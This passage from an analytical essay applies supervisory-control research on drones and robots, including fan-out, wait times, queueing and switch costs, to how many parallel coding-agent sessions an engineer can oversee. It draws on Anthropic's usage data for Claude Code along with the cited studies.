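A typical run is too short for an engineer to do much else. But the average Copilot run time is slightly above the 90th percentile because a few very long runs pull it up. The percentiles Liu and colleagues report imply that the longest tenth of runs account for at least two thirds of all running time. An engineer could look after another session during those runs, so a single typical neglect time for coding agents would be misleading.

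A long run does not always mean that the agent has made many decisions alone. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, took more than a minute, but that these calls made up 85% of the total time spent on tools. An agent waiting for a slow test suite is easy to leave alone, even if its judgment is poor. Speed also affects run length, as it did with the robots. Anthropic offers a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which shortens runs without making the agent less capable.

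The longest Claude Code runs suggest that how long an agent is left alone depends partly on its user. The 99.9th-percentile run length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability was not the only cause, and that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Newcomers giving the agent less freedom could explain the drop, but Anthropic points out that people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work could too. These are also the most extreme runs, so they are weak evidence about ordinary engineers.

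Agents also do more per prompt for users who know the task well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with an AI model rating each user's expertise on a five-point scale from the transcript. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions by the agent and an expert's to about 12. With the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors held constant, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert. Part of the raw gap therefore probably reflects differences in what novices and experts work on. The result fits Olsen and Wood's view that a user's understanding lengthens neglect time, but the scale measures knowledge of the task, not of the agent.

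### Interruptions and approvals

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. An engineer who keeps that setting can leave the agent alone only until its next request, however capable the model is. Users can also let it act without asking. According to Anthropic, people who have had fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who have had 750 do it in over 40%.

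Interruptions also increase with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to a difference in how they supervise: newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms of the fan-out model, people plan to leave the agent alone for longer as they gain experience, but they keep watching it.

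This is plausible, but the people with 750 sessions are very heavy users. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who never came to trust the agent may have given up long before reaching that point. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people step in at the right moments.

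In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is similar to steering a robot away from a dead end. In another 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions were unrelated to trust. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the requirements had changed.

On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stops because a request is vague (13%) or because it lacks passwords or access (12%). An engineer can prevent some of these stops by choosing the approach and arranging access beforehand. How long an agent can work unaided therefore depends partly on its instructions, not only on the agent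 itself.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, or in other words, that potential fan-out is higher than actual fan-out. The staff figures alone don't show this, because better models would also need less help. Showing that gap requires a separate measure of what the agent can do.

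### Why a time horizon is not neglect time

The obvious measure for a coding agent is its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes one such measurement in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Anthropic quotes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but the older figure is enough to show the problem.

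The five-hour figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. Anthropic itself warns that it is not directly comparable with the length of Claude Code runs, the longest of which then lasted about 42 minutes. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people use only a seventh of what the agent can do. If an agent finishes a five-hour task in 40 minutes, an engineer can leave it for at most 40 minutes before it needs a new task.

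At its 50% time horizon, a model fails half the time, and the figure doesn't show when the failed runs went wrong, which an engineer needs to know to decide when to come back. An agent that misreads a request after 10 minutes and one that makes a mistake in the last few minutes both count as one failure.

The test also has no user who might interrupt the agent because it seems slow, or come back early out of caution. In its runs with Claude Code and Codex, METR gave the agent a budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, and kept telling it how many were left. A time horizon is therefore evidence of the agent's capability but not of the engineer's estimate, and it can't be used as a number of minutes in the fan-out equation.

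When an engineer interrupts a coding agent, researchers could copy the session and its code at that moment and let the copy continue until its work is no longer acceptable. The time this takes would show how much too early the engineer stepped in. This would be a more direct measurement than in the second escape-room game, where Perkins and colleagues had to estimate the remaining time from the agent's planned path.

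## Queues and problems nobody has noticed

The fan-out equation assumes that sessions need attention one at a time and that the engineer responds as soon as they do. In practice, two agents may finish together, or one may stop while the engineer is looking at something else. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the resulting delays to the equation and measured them in people supervising four simulated drones. Most of the delay came from problems that the operators had not noticed.

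### Three kinds of wait

A drone begins to wait when its performance falls below the acceptable level, either suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually, as when its navigation drifts. The wait ends when the operator fixes the problem. Cummings and Mitchell divide this waiting time by its cause.

A drone in trouble can face three kinds of wait. The interaction wait is the time the operator takes to work out what is wrong, decide what to do and enter a command. If the operator is busy with another drone when the trouble starts, there is also a queue wait until they finish with it. The third kind happens when the operator has lost situation awareness, meaning they have lost track of what is happening and don't know that the drone needs help. Overwork or boredom can cause this.

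The interaction wait is already part of interaction time (IT), so Cummings and Mitchell add only the other two to the equation, as wait time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, the original equation gives a fan-out of 11. If each drone also waits 1.5 minutes for the operator's attention, fan-out falls to 10/2.5 + 1, or 5. The same wait reduces fan-out less when interactions are long. With a neglect time of 50 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, the original fan-out is again 11, but a 1.5-minute wait lowers it only to 8.7.

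The new formula counts waiting time as if it were the operator's work. This is defensible for an unnoticed problem, since the operator should have been dealing with it. But during a queue wait the operator is working on another drone, so the formula counts the same minutes twice. Queue waits also get longer as the team grows, so a fan-out calculated this way depends on how many drones the operator had when the waits were measured. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more cautious upper limit on how many drones a person can control, not as a prediction.

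### The four-drone experiment

Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated real drones. The drones flew themselves and started with a complete plan of routes, targets and deadlines. The operator had to change the plan after an unexpected event, such as a new target or danger zone. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 of these events and one with 13.

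Cummings and Mitchell compared four kinds of decision support, with three people using each:

- a table of text listing targets, times and the next action due
- a coloured timeline showing the next 15 minutes for each drone
- the timeline plus a scheduling aid, which highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested moving a deadline
- the timeline plus automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

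*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) is an earlier and fuller report of the same experiment, and it explains how the researchers scored the waits. They reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, drone positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. A wait began with an event, such as a drone entering a danger zone, and ended with the action that corrected it. The averages below are for total waiting time in a half-hour session, and the correlations are with a score for how well the operator carried out the mission.

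| Cause of the wait | Average total | Share of waiting, 7 events | Share of waiting, 13 events | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 seconds | About 32% | About 17% | −0.26 |
| Queue | 35.0 seconds | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Lost situation awareness | 263.7 seconds | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

On average, at least one drone was waiting during nearly 6 of the 30 minutes. Unnoticed waits totaled 10 seconds in the best session and almost 14 minutes in the worst. The queue's share doubled when there were more unexpected events, but it remained small. The share for lost situation awareness rose from 63% to 72%, which was not a statistically significant change.

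The scoring rules blur the boundary between the last two rows. Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as queueing if the operator was busy with another drone and then moved promptly to the waiting one. They attributed any wait that fitted neither of the other categories to lost situation awareness. By these rules, the six minutes that Amelia's session C spent waiting for a one-line answer would count as queueing, because she was reading B's code and turned to C as soon as she finished, even though she didn't know C was waiting. Conversely, the unnoticed total may include problems that an operator saw but put off.

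The correlation of −0.89 also comes partly from how the two measures were calculated, because each missed target both lowered the score and automatically added 30 seconds of waiting time.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into their formula, the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the type of decision support. The drop was smallest when arming and firing were automatic, but even then operators failed to notice some drones that needed a new plan.

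With three people per version, one unusually good or bad operator could change a group's result, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence. Cummings and Mitchell themselves warn against generalizing from so few people. The main result is somewhat stronger, because unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in all four versions and at both workloads. Mitchell and colleagues go further and conclude that no amount of vehicle autonomy can remove the limit on what an operator can handle. Autonomy shortens interactions and queues, but a person still has to keep track of events. They acknowledge that their operators were not experts and that more training would probably have reduced the unnoticed waits, though they expected these to remain the largest part of the waiting.

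Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that waits caused by inattention were longer when operators were busier. When they included this relationship in a simulation, it reproduced their data more accurately and better predicted results for other teams of vehicles. An extra vehicle therefore lengthens the queue and also makes the operator slower to notice trouble with the vehicles already there.

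### The scheduling aid

The people with the scheduling aid did worst, although it was meant to prevent exactly the pile-ups that cause queues. Operators could ask to postpone a target's deadline, and the aid suggested when to do so. The simulation approved a request made *t* seconds before the deadline with probability

1 − e^(−*t*/450)

which is about 86% at 15 minutes, 49% at 5 minutes and 12% at 1 minute. Operators didn't know the formula, but their instructors had told them that early requests were more likely to succeed. Many nevertheless kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited. They also tended to forget that postponing one target changed when the drone would reach the next ones.

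Mitchell and colleagues blame the highlighting, which they say showed problems so far ahead that people tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones when they should have been dealing with what was about to happen. Solving one conflict sometimes created another. People with the plain text table had no such forecast and used postponements only for deadlines they were about to miss. They scored about as well as people who had the timeline without the aid.

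The group with the scheduling aid scored significantly lower than the group with automatic firing, but only in the busier sessions. In the quieter sessions, all four groups did about equally well. The highlighting was particular to this simulation, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that a differently designed aid might not have the same effect.

Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One operator lost track of where a drone should go and abandoned it. The drone circled over a target for more than seven minutes and missed its last three targets, but the operator kept two of the others close to their plans. Another operator tried to rescue a drone that had been circling for nearly five minutes while keeping up with the other three, and made serious mistakes with all of them. After the operator gave up on that drone's targets, the rest of the mission went much better. An engineer who has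 lost track of one session may do better to stop it than to let it disrupt the others.

### A queue with one engineer

Agents wait in a queue even if the engineer notices everything immediately. In the earlier example, agents run for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention. Plain fan-out allows five sessions, with four always working, but only if every run takes exactly 20 minutes and every interaction exactly 5.

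Real timings vary. A standard way to model this is to assume exponential times, which means that short runs are common, long ones are rare, and the time an agent has already run says nothing about when it will stop. With *N* sessions and one engineer who takes them in order, the share of time in which no session needs attention is

1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *k*)!] × (IT/NT)^*k*, summed from *k* = 0 to *N*

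For four sessions, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.094, or about 3.22. The engineer is free for 1/3.22 of the time, or 31%, and busy for 69%. Each 5 minutes of the engineer's work starts a run that lasts 20 minutes on average, so an average of 20/5 × 0.69, or 2.8, agents are working at any time.

| Sessions | Engineer busy | Agents working | Sessions waiting in the queue | Average queue wait |
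|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 88% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 97% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 16 minutes |

Five sessions now keep 3.2 agents working on average instead of 4, because sometimes all five are running and the engineer has nothing to do, and at other times several need attention at once. Going from five sessions to eight fills most of the engineer's free time, but it raises the average by only 0.7 and leaves about three sessions waiting. The average can never exceed four, however many sessions the engineer opens.

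These waits are modest because a session that is waiting cannot ask for anything else. Work that arrives from outside behaves differently. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives AI-assisted tasks at a steady average rate however long its queue already is. The average wait in their model is

[busy share / (1 − busy share)] × variability × average task time

If task durations are exponentially distributed with an average of 5 minutes, tasks would wait an average of 20 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, compared with 6 minutes in the table. At 97%, the average wait would be more than two and a half hours. For an engineer who supervises sessions and also reviews colleagues' changes, limiting the number of sessions controls only part of the queue.

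The variability term is 0.5 if all tasks take the same time and 1 if task times are exponentially distributed. It rises when a few tasks take very long. Suppose nine interactions out of ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 32. The average is still 5 minutes, but the term is now 2.1, so the average wait in this kind of queue is about twice as long as with exponential times. Bartolucci and Vivo use this to explain how an AI tool can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue, if an occasional mistake later needs a large repair.

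Their model also implies that reviewers with a long queue should check less, because each minute spent on one task delays all the others. This is a mathematical result about what would save time, not an observation of real reviewers. If engineers behave this way, an overloaded engineer will record shorter interactions, and the fan-out equation will then give a higher number of sessions that they can supervise.

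### Where the 70% limit comes from

Researchers often say that an operator's performance gets worse above about 70% utilisation, the share of time the operator spends on tasks. In the queue example, utilisation is just under this limit with four sessions and well over it with five.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis describe three sources for the figure in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*. In 1978, D. K. Schmidt used a queueing model of air traffic controllers and found that task delays rose rapidly as the share of time controllers were busy went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and other colleagues saw the effect again in 2010, when operators worked with planning software to control several drones.

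The three sources don't all measure the same thing. Schmidt's result was about delay, which rises with utilisation in any queue, even if the person serving it never tires or makes a mistake. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the first term rises from 1.9 at 65% utilisation to 3 at 75%, with no sudden change at 70%. The missile study measured how well people did their task, so it is better evidence that being busy makes people worse at it. But the task had deadlines, and delay alone can make an operator miss them.

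Lee and colleagues' own experiment showed no threshold. Twenty-eight people set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working in continuous stretches separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. The researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break, so it rose from a low level to 90% during each stretch. The error rate rose linearly with utilisation, from roughly 28% of decisions when people had been busy a third of the time to 36% at 90%. The effect did not build up from one stretch to the next. But everyone averaged 90% over the whole experiment, so the results can't show what happens to someone who stays at 60% all day.

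Cummings and Mitchell point out that utilisation is also a crude measure of workload, because it counts every busy minute equally. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried to predict how demanding pilots found the work of supervising 12 simulated delivery drones each. Their most accurate models all used the time until the pilot's first correction, which includes refocusing on the problem, and none used the total time spent on the problem. They had usable data from only ten pilots, but the result is a reason to doubt that two engineers who are both busy 70% of the time have the same workload.

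The 70% figure is therefore best taken as a rough warning for parallel sessions. Part of the evidence for it concerns queue delays, which matter less when a coding agent is waiting. The figure also includes all of the engineer's other work, so someone who spends a third of the day in meetings and on their own code will pass 70% with two of the sessions in the table.

### Scheduling and spare time

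An engineer can shorten the total time that sessions spend waiting by choosing which to handle first. Suppose three sessions are waiting, and they need a 1-minute answer, a 4-minute correction and a 15-minute review. If the engineer handles them in that order, the sessions wait 0, 1 and 5 minutes, or 6 in total. The opposite order takes the engineer the same 20 minutes, but the sessions wait 0, 15 and 19 minutes, or 34 in total.

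Sycara and Lewis report two experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots that could signal when they were stuck. In one, operators who saw all the requests for help did better than those who saw only the oldest, even though every failure took equally long to fix. In the other, repair times varied, and the display directed some operators to the shortest job. Those operators missed fewer victims than people who saw all the requests. They also made fewer false identifications than people who had to take requests in order of arrival, and seemed to fix more failures.

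Taking the shortest job first ignores what each robot does while it waits. A robot that has rolled over is useless until someone rights it, whereas one that keeps searching an area it has already covered may still find something. Sycara and Lewis therefore use a later model in which some delays do more harm than others. Similarly, it would make sense to move a coding session up the queue if other work depends on it.

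*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) presents a method that orders the operator's tasks so that robots get back to working alone sooner. In simulations, robots sat idle for less time with this method than with other standard ones, and a team surveyed an area much faster than when the operator took requests in order of arrival. Mau also found that the largest team a person can manage is at least as large as plain fan-out, and may be larger when run and interaction times vary or the robots differ.

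This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who cut fan-out by up to two thirds, but the queue example shows how both can be right. With five sessions, the number that plain fan-out allows, random timing leaves the engineer free 20% of the time. A sixth session uses some of that time and raises the number of working agents from 3.2 to 3.5, so going beyond five can be useful. But it also makes every session wait longer, and Cummings and Mitchell count waiting as a loss. The right limit depends on how much harm waiting does.

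Giving an operator free time can help more than adding another robot. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, the operator did best with about half the possible number of robots. This advantage held under different assumptions about how much of the spare time the operator spent on the robots. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even when the simulation reduced the pair's results by a fifth to account for communication between them.

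Their experiment with people gives some support for this. With 14 robots of two kinds, people working in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure. The pairs had attention to spare, but the experiment did not show that they used it to get more from their robots.

The benefit of spare time in the simulation depends on the robots' performance declining steadily from the moment the operator leaves them. A coding agent on the right track doesn't decline this way, so spare time helps only when an agent has gone wrong and the engineer is free to discover the problem.

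### What an idle agent costs

A drone that waits burns fuel and may fly into danger or miss its target. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Predator accident in Bosnia in 1999, in which ice on the aircraft gave the crew so much extra work that they responded too late. They also point out that if a plan includes slack, waiting does almost no harm until the slack runs out, after which a few more seconds may lose the target. In their simulation, each drone was scheduled to reach every target 30 seconds early. They did not measure how much harm the waits did, and in the formula, every minute of waiting counts as equally harmful.

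When a coding agent waits for its supervisor, usually the only loss is time. The delay can do more harm if a colleague needs the change or if others alter the same code in the meantime, but the supervisor normally has hours rather than seconds to respond.

With the waits from the queue example's table, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of 4.3 for two open sessions and 1.9 for eight. The second figure suggests that eight sessions are far too many, but they would get about 40% more work done than four if the engineer could stay 97% busy without getting slower or more careless. When an agent's waiting does little harm, the number of idle agents is a poor guide to how many sessions to run, because the engineer's attention is scarcer than the agents' time.

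Engineers can also control when work arrives. A drone operator has to deal with a new threat when it appears, but an engineer can hold back the next task while two sessions are already waiting, or start a long one just before a meeting. Engineers don't need permission to do this, unlike the operators who kept asking for postponements. But planning takes attention too, and an engineer can easily spend ten minutes arranging future sessions while an agent waits for a yes-or-no answer.

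A dashboard for coding agents can remove another part of the problem by detecting that an agent has stopped or asked a question and alerting the engineer. An unnoticed wait then becomes an ordinary queue wait. In a test of the dashboard that Long and colleagues built, alerts shortened the time developers took to notice a problem. Developers knew when agents needed them but did not always know how to steer the agents.

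An agent that has misread its task and carries on sends no alert. This is the closest match to the unnoticed drone. A drone circling over a target only loses time, but the agent also keeps adding changes that someone will have to find and undo. The queue model counts that agent as working, so some of the 2.8 or 3.9 working agents in the table may be producing nothing useful.

These losses can easily match those from the queue. With four sessions, the average queue wait is 4 minutes per run. If one run in four goes wrong after 4 minutes and continues unnoticed for the remaining 16, that wastes an average of 4 minutes per run, before any time spent on repairs. Shortening the queue would not recover any of that wasted time. To catch the problems sooner, the engineer would have to check agents that appear to be doing well, but an engineer who is busy 97% of the time answering stopped agents has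 almost no time to do so.

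## The cost of switching between vehicles or sessions

An engineer who switches from one coding session to another needs some time before they can do anything useful in the second. The fan-out equation has no separate term for this time. Estimates of it range from a fraction of a second to 23 minutes, mainly because people use "switching cost" to mean three different things.

### Three costs with one name

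In psychology, "switch cost" usually means the slight slowing when someone changes from one simple task to another. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters and asked them to classify the digit as odd or even, or the letter as a vowel or a consonant. In five experiments the task changed on every second trial, so people always knew what was coming, but they were still slower after a change. Having up to 0.6 seconds to prepare reduced the slowing. Much of it remained even with 1.2 seconds, but only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can't finish adjusting to the new task until they see its first item.

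Delays of this kind last a fraction of a second. At half a second each, 100 switches a day take an engineer less than a minute, so these delays can't be what limits the number of sessions.

The second cost is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the interrupted task. Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain it with a model of how people remember goals. They argue that an unfinished goal fades like other memories while the person attends to something else, and that memory doesn't keep it in a special state. To return to the goal, the person needs to have fixed it in mind before leaving and to find a cue that brings it back. The model reproduced how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs in which the solver has to set one goal aside to work on another.

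Hodgetts and Jones tested the idea with a similar puzzle in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*. People took longer to resume a problem if the interruption was longer or more complex. In other experiments, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the break, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed during it.

In puzzles like these, the lag lasts seconds, which may be serious for a drone operator with a deadline but hardly matters to an engineer whose agent has been running for 20 minutes. The result about cues is more worrying for the engineer, because a coding agent keeps changing files and adding terminal output while the engineer is away, whereas a half-solved puzzle normally looks the same after a break.

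The third cost is the time it takes to rebuild an understanding of a complex problem. *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, a blog post by alexriosme, describes a reviewer who leaves a database change that touches three tables to look at another agent's work. Twenty minutes later, the three tables are still on the screen, but the reviewer has forgotten why the change needs all of them. Working that out again can take minutes, and the time depends much more on how hard the problem is than on how quickly the reviewer can change tasks. This is the cost that can reduce the number of sessions an engineer can supervise.

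### Switching between robots

Researchers have had trouble measuring how long operators take to catch up when they switch between robots, because there is no clear point where catching up ends and solving the problem begins. Crandall and colleagues call this catch-up time the switching interval. They estimated it from their recovery curves, as the time before the robot's performance began to rise substantially, and warned that the estimate might not always be accurate. One difficulty is that a robot's performance can't rise until it receives a command, so an operator who understands the situation immediately but takes ten seconds to enter a route will appear slow to catch up.

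Cummings and Mitchell had the same difficulty in their four-drone experiment. Their software tracked the cursor and the controls, so they knew which drone an operator was dealing with, but not when the operator had finished reorienting and started on the problem. They therefore counted reorientation as part of the interaction time. They suggested that physiological measurements or a more carefully designed scenario might separate the two. Code editor logs have the same limitation, because they can show when an engineer opened a session or typed something but not when the engineer understood the session.

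In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising four or eight robots were faster when they repeated an action than when they changed to a different one. Changing took longer when the robots were more autonomous, but the number of robots made no difference. These switches were between kinds of action, not simply between robots, which suggests that moving to another robot takes less time if the operator does the same thing there.

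*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which autonomy also slowed people down. Sixteen people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They took longer to notice and deal with the robot stopping when it followed a series of waypoints than when they steered it directly. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that more autonomy lets people become engaged in another task. A more autonomous coding agent could therefore take longer to return to, which would offset some of the gain from its longer neglect time.

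Whether the operator chooses the switch may matter too. In the search-and-rescue experiments in the last section, people who could pick which robot to help did better on several measures than people who had to take the oldest request. Lewis, Chien and colleagues consider two explanations in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*. People may be less efficient when they haven't chosen the switch, or the queue may have sent people to distant robots in unfamiliar surroundings, while those with a choice stayed close to where they had just been working.

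Lewis and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the one before it. With six robots, the average was 22.7 for people who followed the queue and 23.1 for people who chose robots themselves, so the choosers were not saving effort by staying nearby. The difference was not significant with eight robots either. The first explanation remains possible, but the distances don't directly support it. They are also a rough measure, because they include switches to mark victims as well as switches to repair robots.

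If unchosen switches do slow people down more, a dashboard that always opens the next session for the engineer would lose some of the time it saves by good scheduling. But in the second experiment, people who could choose reported more frustration than those who followed a queue.

### Adding switch cost to fan-out

Whetten and colleagues credit Michael Goodrich and others with extending the fan-out model to include switch costs and mixed teams of robots. The extension changes the test of whether one person can manage a given team, and the experiments behind it found that switch costs can be high and that they vary between tasks. For a team of identical robots or sessions, the simplest version adds a switch cost, S, to each interaction:

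FO = NT / (IT + S) + 1

In the earlier example, 20-minute runs and 5-minute interactions gave a fan-out of five. If the engineer also needs 3 minutes to get back into each session, the fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1, or 3.5. The number of agents working at any moment falls from four to 2.5.

The same switch cost does more harm when runs are short. Without it, each row of this table would have a fan-out of five.

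| Neglect time and interaction time | Fan-out, S = 1 minute | Fan-out, S = 3 minutes | Fan-out, S = 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes and 1 minute | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 minutes and 5 minutes | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 minutes and 15 minutes | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The median run of a coding agent lasts about a minute, so an engineer who needs 3 minutes to get into another session will usually do better to wait. Parallel sessions make more sense for long runs, if the engineer can tell in advance which runs will be long.

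Switching reduces the benefit of parallel work but doesn't necessarily cancel it. In the 20-minute example, an engineer who stays with one session completes an interaction every 25 minutes, or 2.4 an hour. A fully occupied engineer with several sessions completes one every 8 minutes, or 7.5 an hour. If switching took no time, they would complete 12 an hour. These figures assume that the engineer does nothing useful while waiting for the single session, and that their judgment is as good in the eighth interaction as in the first.

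Anyone using the formula also has to avoid counting the switch twice. Nickerson and Skiena point out that Olsen and Wood's interaction time already includes the time it takes to move attention between robots. Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as lasting until the robot's performance climbs again, so their neglect time includes the switch. In the example, an engineer who starts timing when they open a session's window will record an interaction time of 8 minutes, not 5, because it includes the 3-minute switch. Adding another 3 would give a fan-out of 2.8, which is too low. Counting the 3 minutes as neglect time would give 23/5 + 1, or 5.6, which is too high because the engineer is busy during those minutes.

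### How programmers resume their work

Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed more than 10,000 recorded periods of work by 86 programmers. According to alexriosme's account of their 2011 paper, programmers typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption. When interrupted while editing a method, a small unit of code, they resumed within a minute only 10% of the time. Programmers started editing without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7% of the recorded periods. Rini van Solingen had found a similar delay in the 1990s.

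If switching takes 10 minutes, fan-out in the 20-minute example is 2.3, and if it takes 15 minutes, fan-out is exactly two. But the time until the first edit probably overestimates S for someone supervising agents. Programmers read code for many reasons, and some of what they did before editing was surely progress on the task, not just recovery. An engineer returning to a coding session also often doesn't need to edit anything and may only have to answer a question.

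The programmers in the recordings were also returning to their own work. When an engineer opens an agent's finished change for the first time, they have no earlier understanding of that code to recover. They only have to recall what they asked for and why. Reading the new code is part of review time, and an engineer would have to do it even with only one session open. The 10-to-15-minute figure fits better when an engineer leaves a review halfway through and comes back later.

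alexriosme makes a more pessimistic calculation. If five agents each take 20 minutes, one finishes every 4 minutes on average, and an engineer who needs 10 to 15 minutes to resume a task never gets back to full concentration. This would be true of someone who drops everything whenever an agent finishes and restarts that agent at once. If the engineer completes each review first, the other agents wait, and the engineer sets the pace. Fewer agents will be working, but their requests won't keep breaking up the engineer's reviews.

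The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover their focus has a weaker basis. alexriosme traces it to a 2006 interview with Gloria Mark, who studies attention at work, and says that nobody has found a paper containing the number. Mark's field research timed how long office workers took to return to an interrupted task, but that interval includes all the other work they did in between. Someone who returns after 23 minutes may need only one minute to refocus, so 23 minutes is not a suitable value for S in the fan-out equation. A 2008 paper by Mark and two colleagues found that people do finish interrupted work, but under more pressure and stress.

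### Switching between agents and between drones

Switching between coding agents is probably harder than switching between the drones in most of the experiments, though this is inferred from the tasks rather than measured. Cummings and Mitchell's four drones shared one map and one mission, and each could perform the same six actions. After a switch, the operator had to find out where the drone was and what it was due to do next. Two coding sessions, however, may involve different projects with different rules about what counts as correct.

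Drone operators can also prepare for some switches. In Nickerson and Skiena's example, the operator can start watching a car shortly before it enters a traffic circle because the circles are on the map. An engineer seldom knows when an agent will stop or what it will ask.

Practice may help engineers less than it helps drone operators. alexriosme argues that reviewing code never becomes automatic, because every change is new. That seems right about reading the code, but people can still get better at resuming an interrupted task. In one experiment, people who had 8 seconds' warning of an interruption returned to their task faster than people who had none, but those without a warning improved with practice.

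### Making switches cheaper

Switching between similar tasks should be easier, since the engineer can carry over part of what they already have in mind. alexriosme suggests reviewing changes to the same part of the code together. Suppose three 5-minute reviews are waiting and each normally takes 3 minutes to get into. Reviewing them separately takes 24 minutes. Reviewing them together takes 18 if they are so closely related that only the first needs the extra 3 minutes. But the first agent to finish may have to wait for the others.

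Similarity between tasks has two other drawbacks. Rogers and Monsell found that switch costs rose when the screen also showed a character from the other task. The effect was tiny in absolute terms, but an engineer with several similar terminal windows could make a more serious mistake by typing an instruction into the wrong one. Similar coding tasks are also more likely to change the same files. A reasonable compromise is to choose tasks that change neighbouring files but not the same ones.

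Written notes can leave the engineer with less to remember. Some programmers in Parnin and Rugaber's research deliberately left a compile error in the code, which led them straight back to the right place and kept anyone from mistaking the work for finished. alexriosme recommends a comment saying why the work stopped and what comes next, which takes about 30 seconds to write.

Designers of drone displays have tried to give operators automatic help in recovering from an interruption. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, includes a text list of past events among the tools for this. A coding agent can easily write a similar summary of what it has changed and what it still has to do. But if the agent has misread its task, even a clear summary will describe the wrong task, so the engineer also needs their own record of what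 they asked for.

The timing of a switch also matters. alexriosme cites a 2006 experiment by Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan in which people interrupted in the middle of a task made twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks, and reported up to twice the anxiety. A person supervising coding agents can easily avoid switching in the middle of a task, because the agents can usually wait.

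In Amelia's half-hour, for instance, session C waited 6 minutes for an answer while she finished reviewing B. If she had seen the question immediately and answered it in a minute, C would have resumed about 5 minutes earlier, but she would then have had to refamiliarize herself with B's code. If that took 3 minutes, she would have spent 3 minutes of her own time to save 5 of an agent's, when work was already waiting for her. If an engineer interrupts every review once in this way, the switching time enters the fan-out equation twice, and fan-out in the 20-minute example falls from 3.5 to 2.8, even without counting the time spent on the questions.

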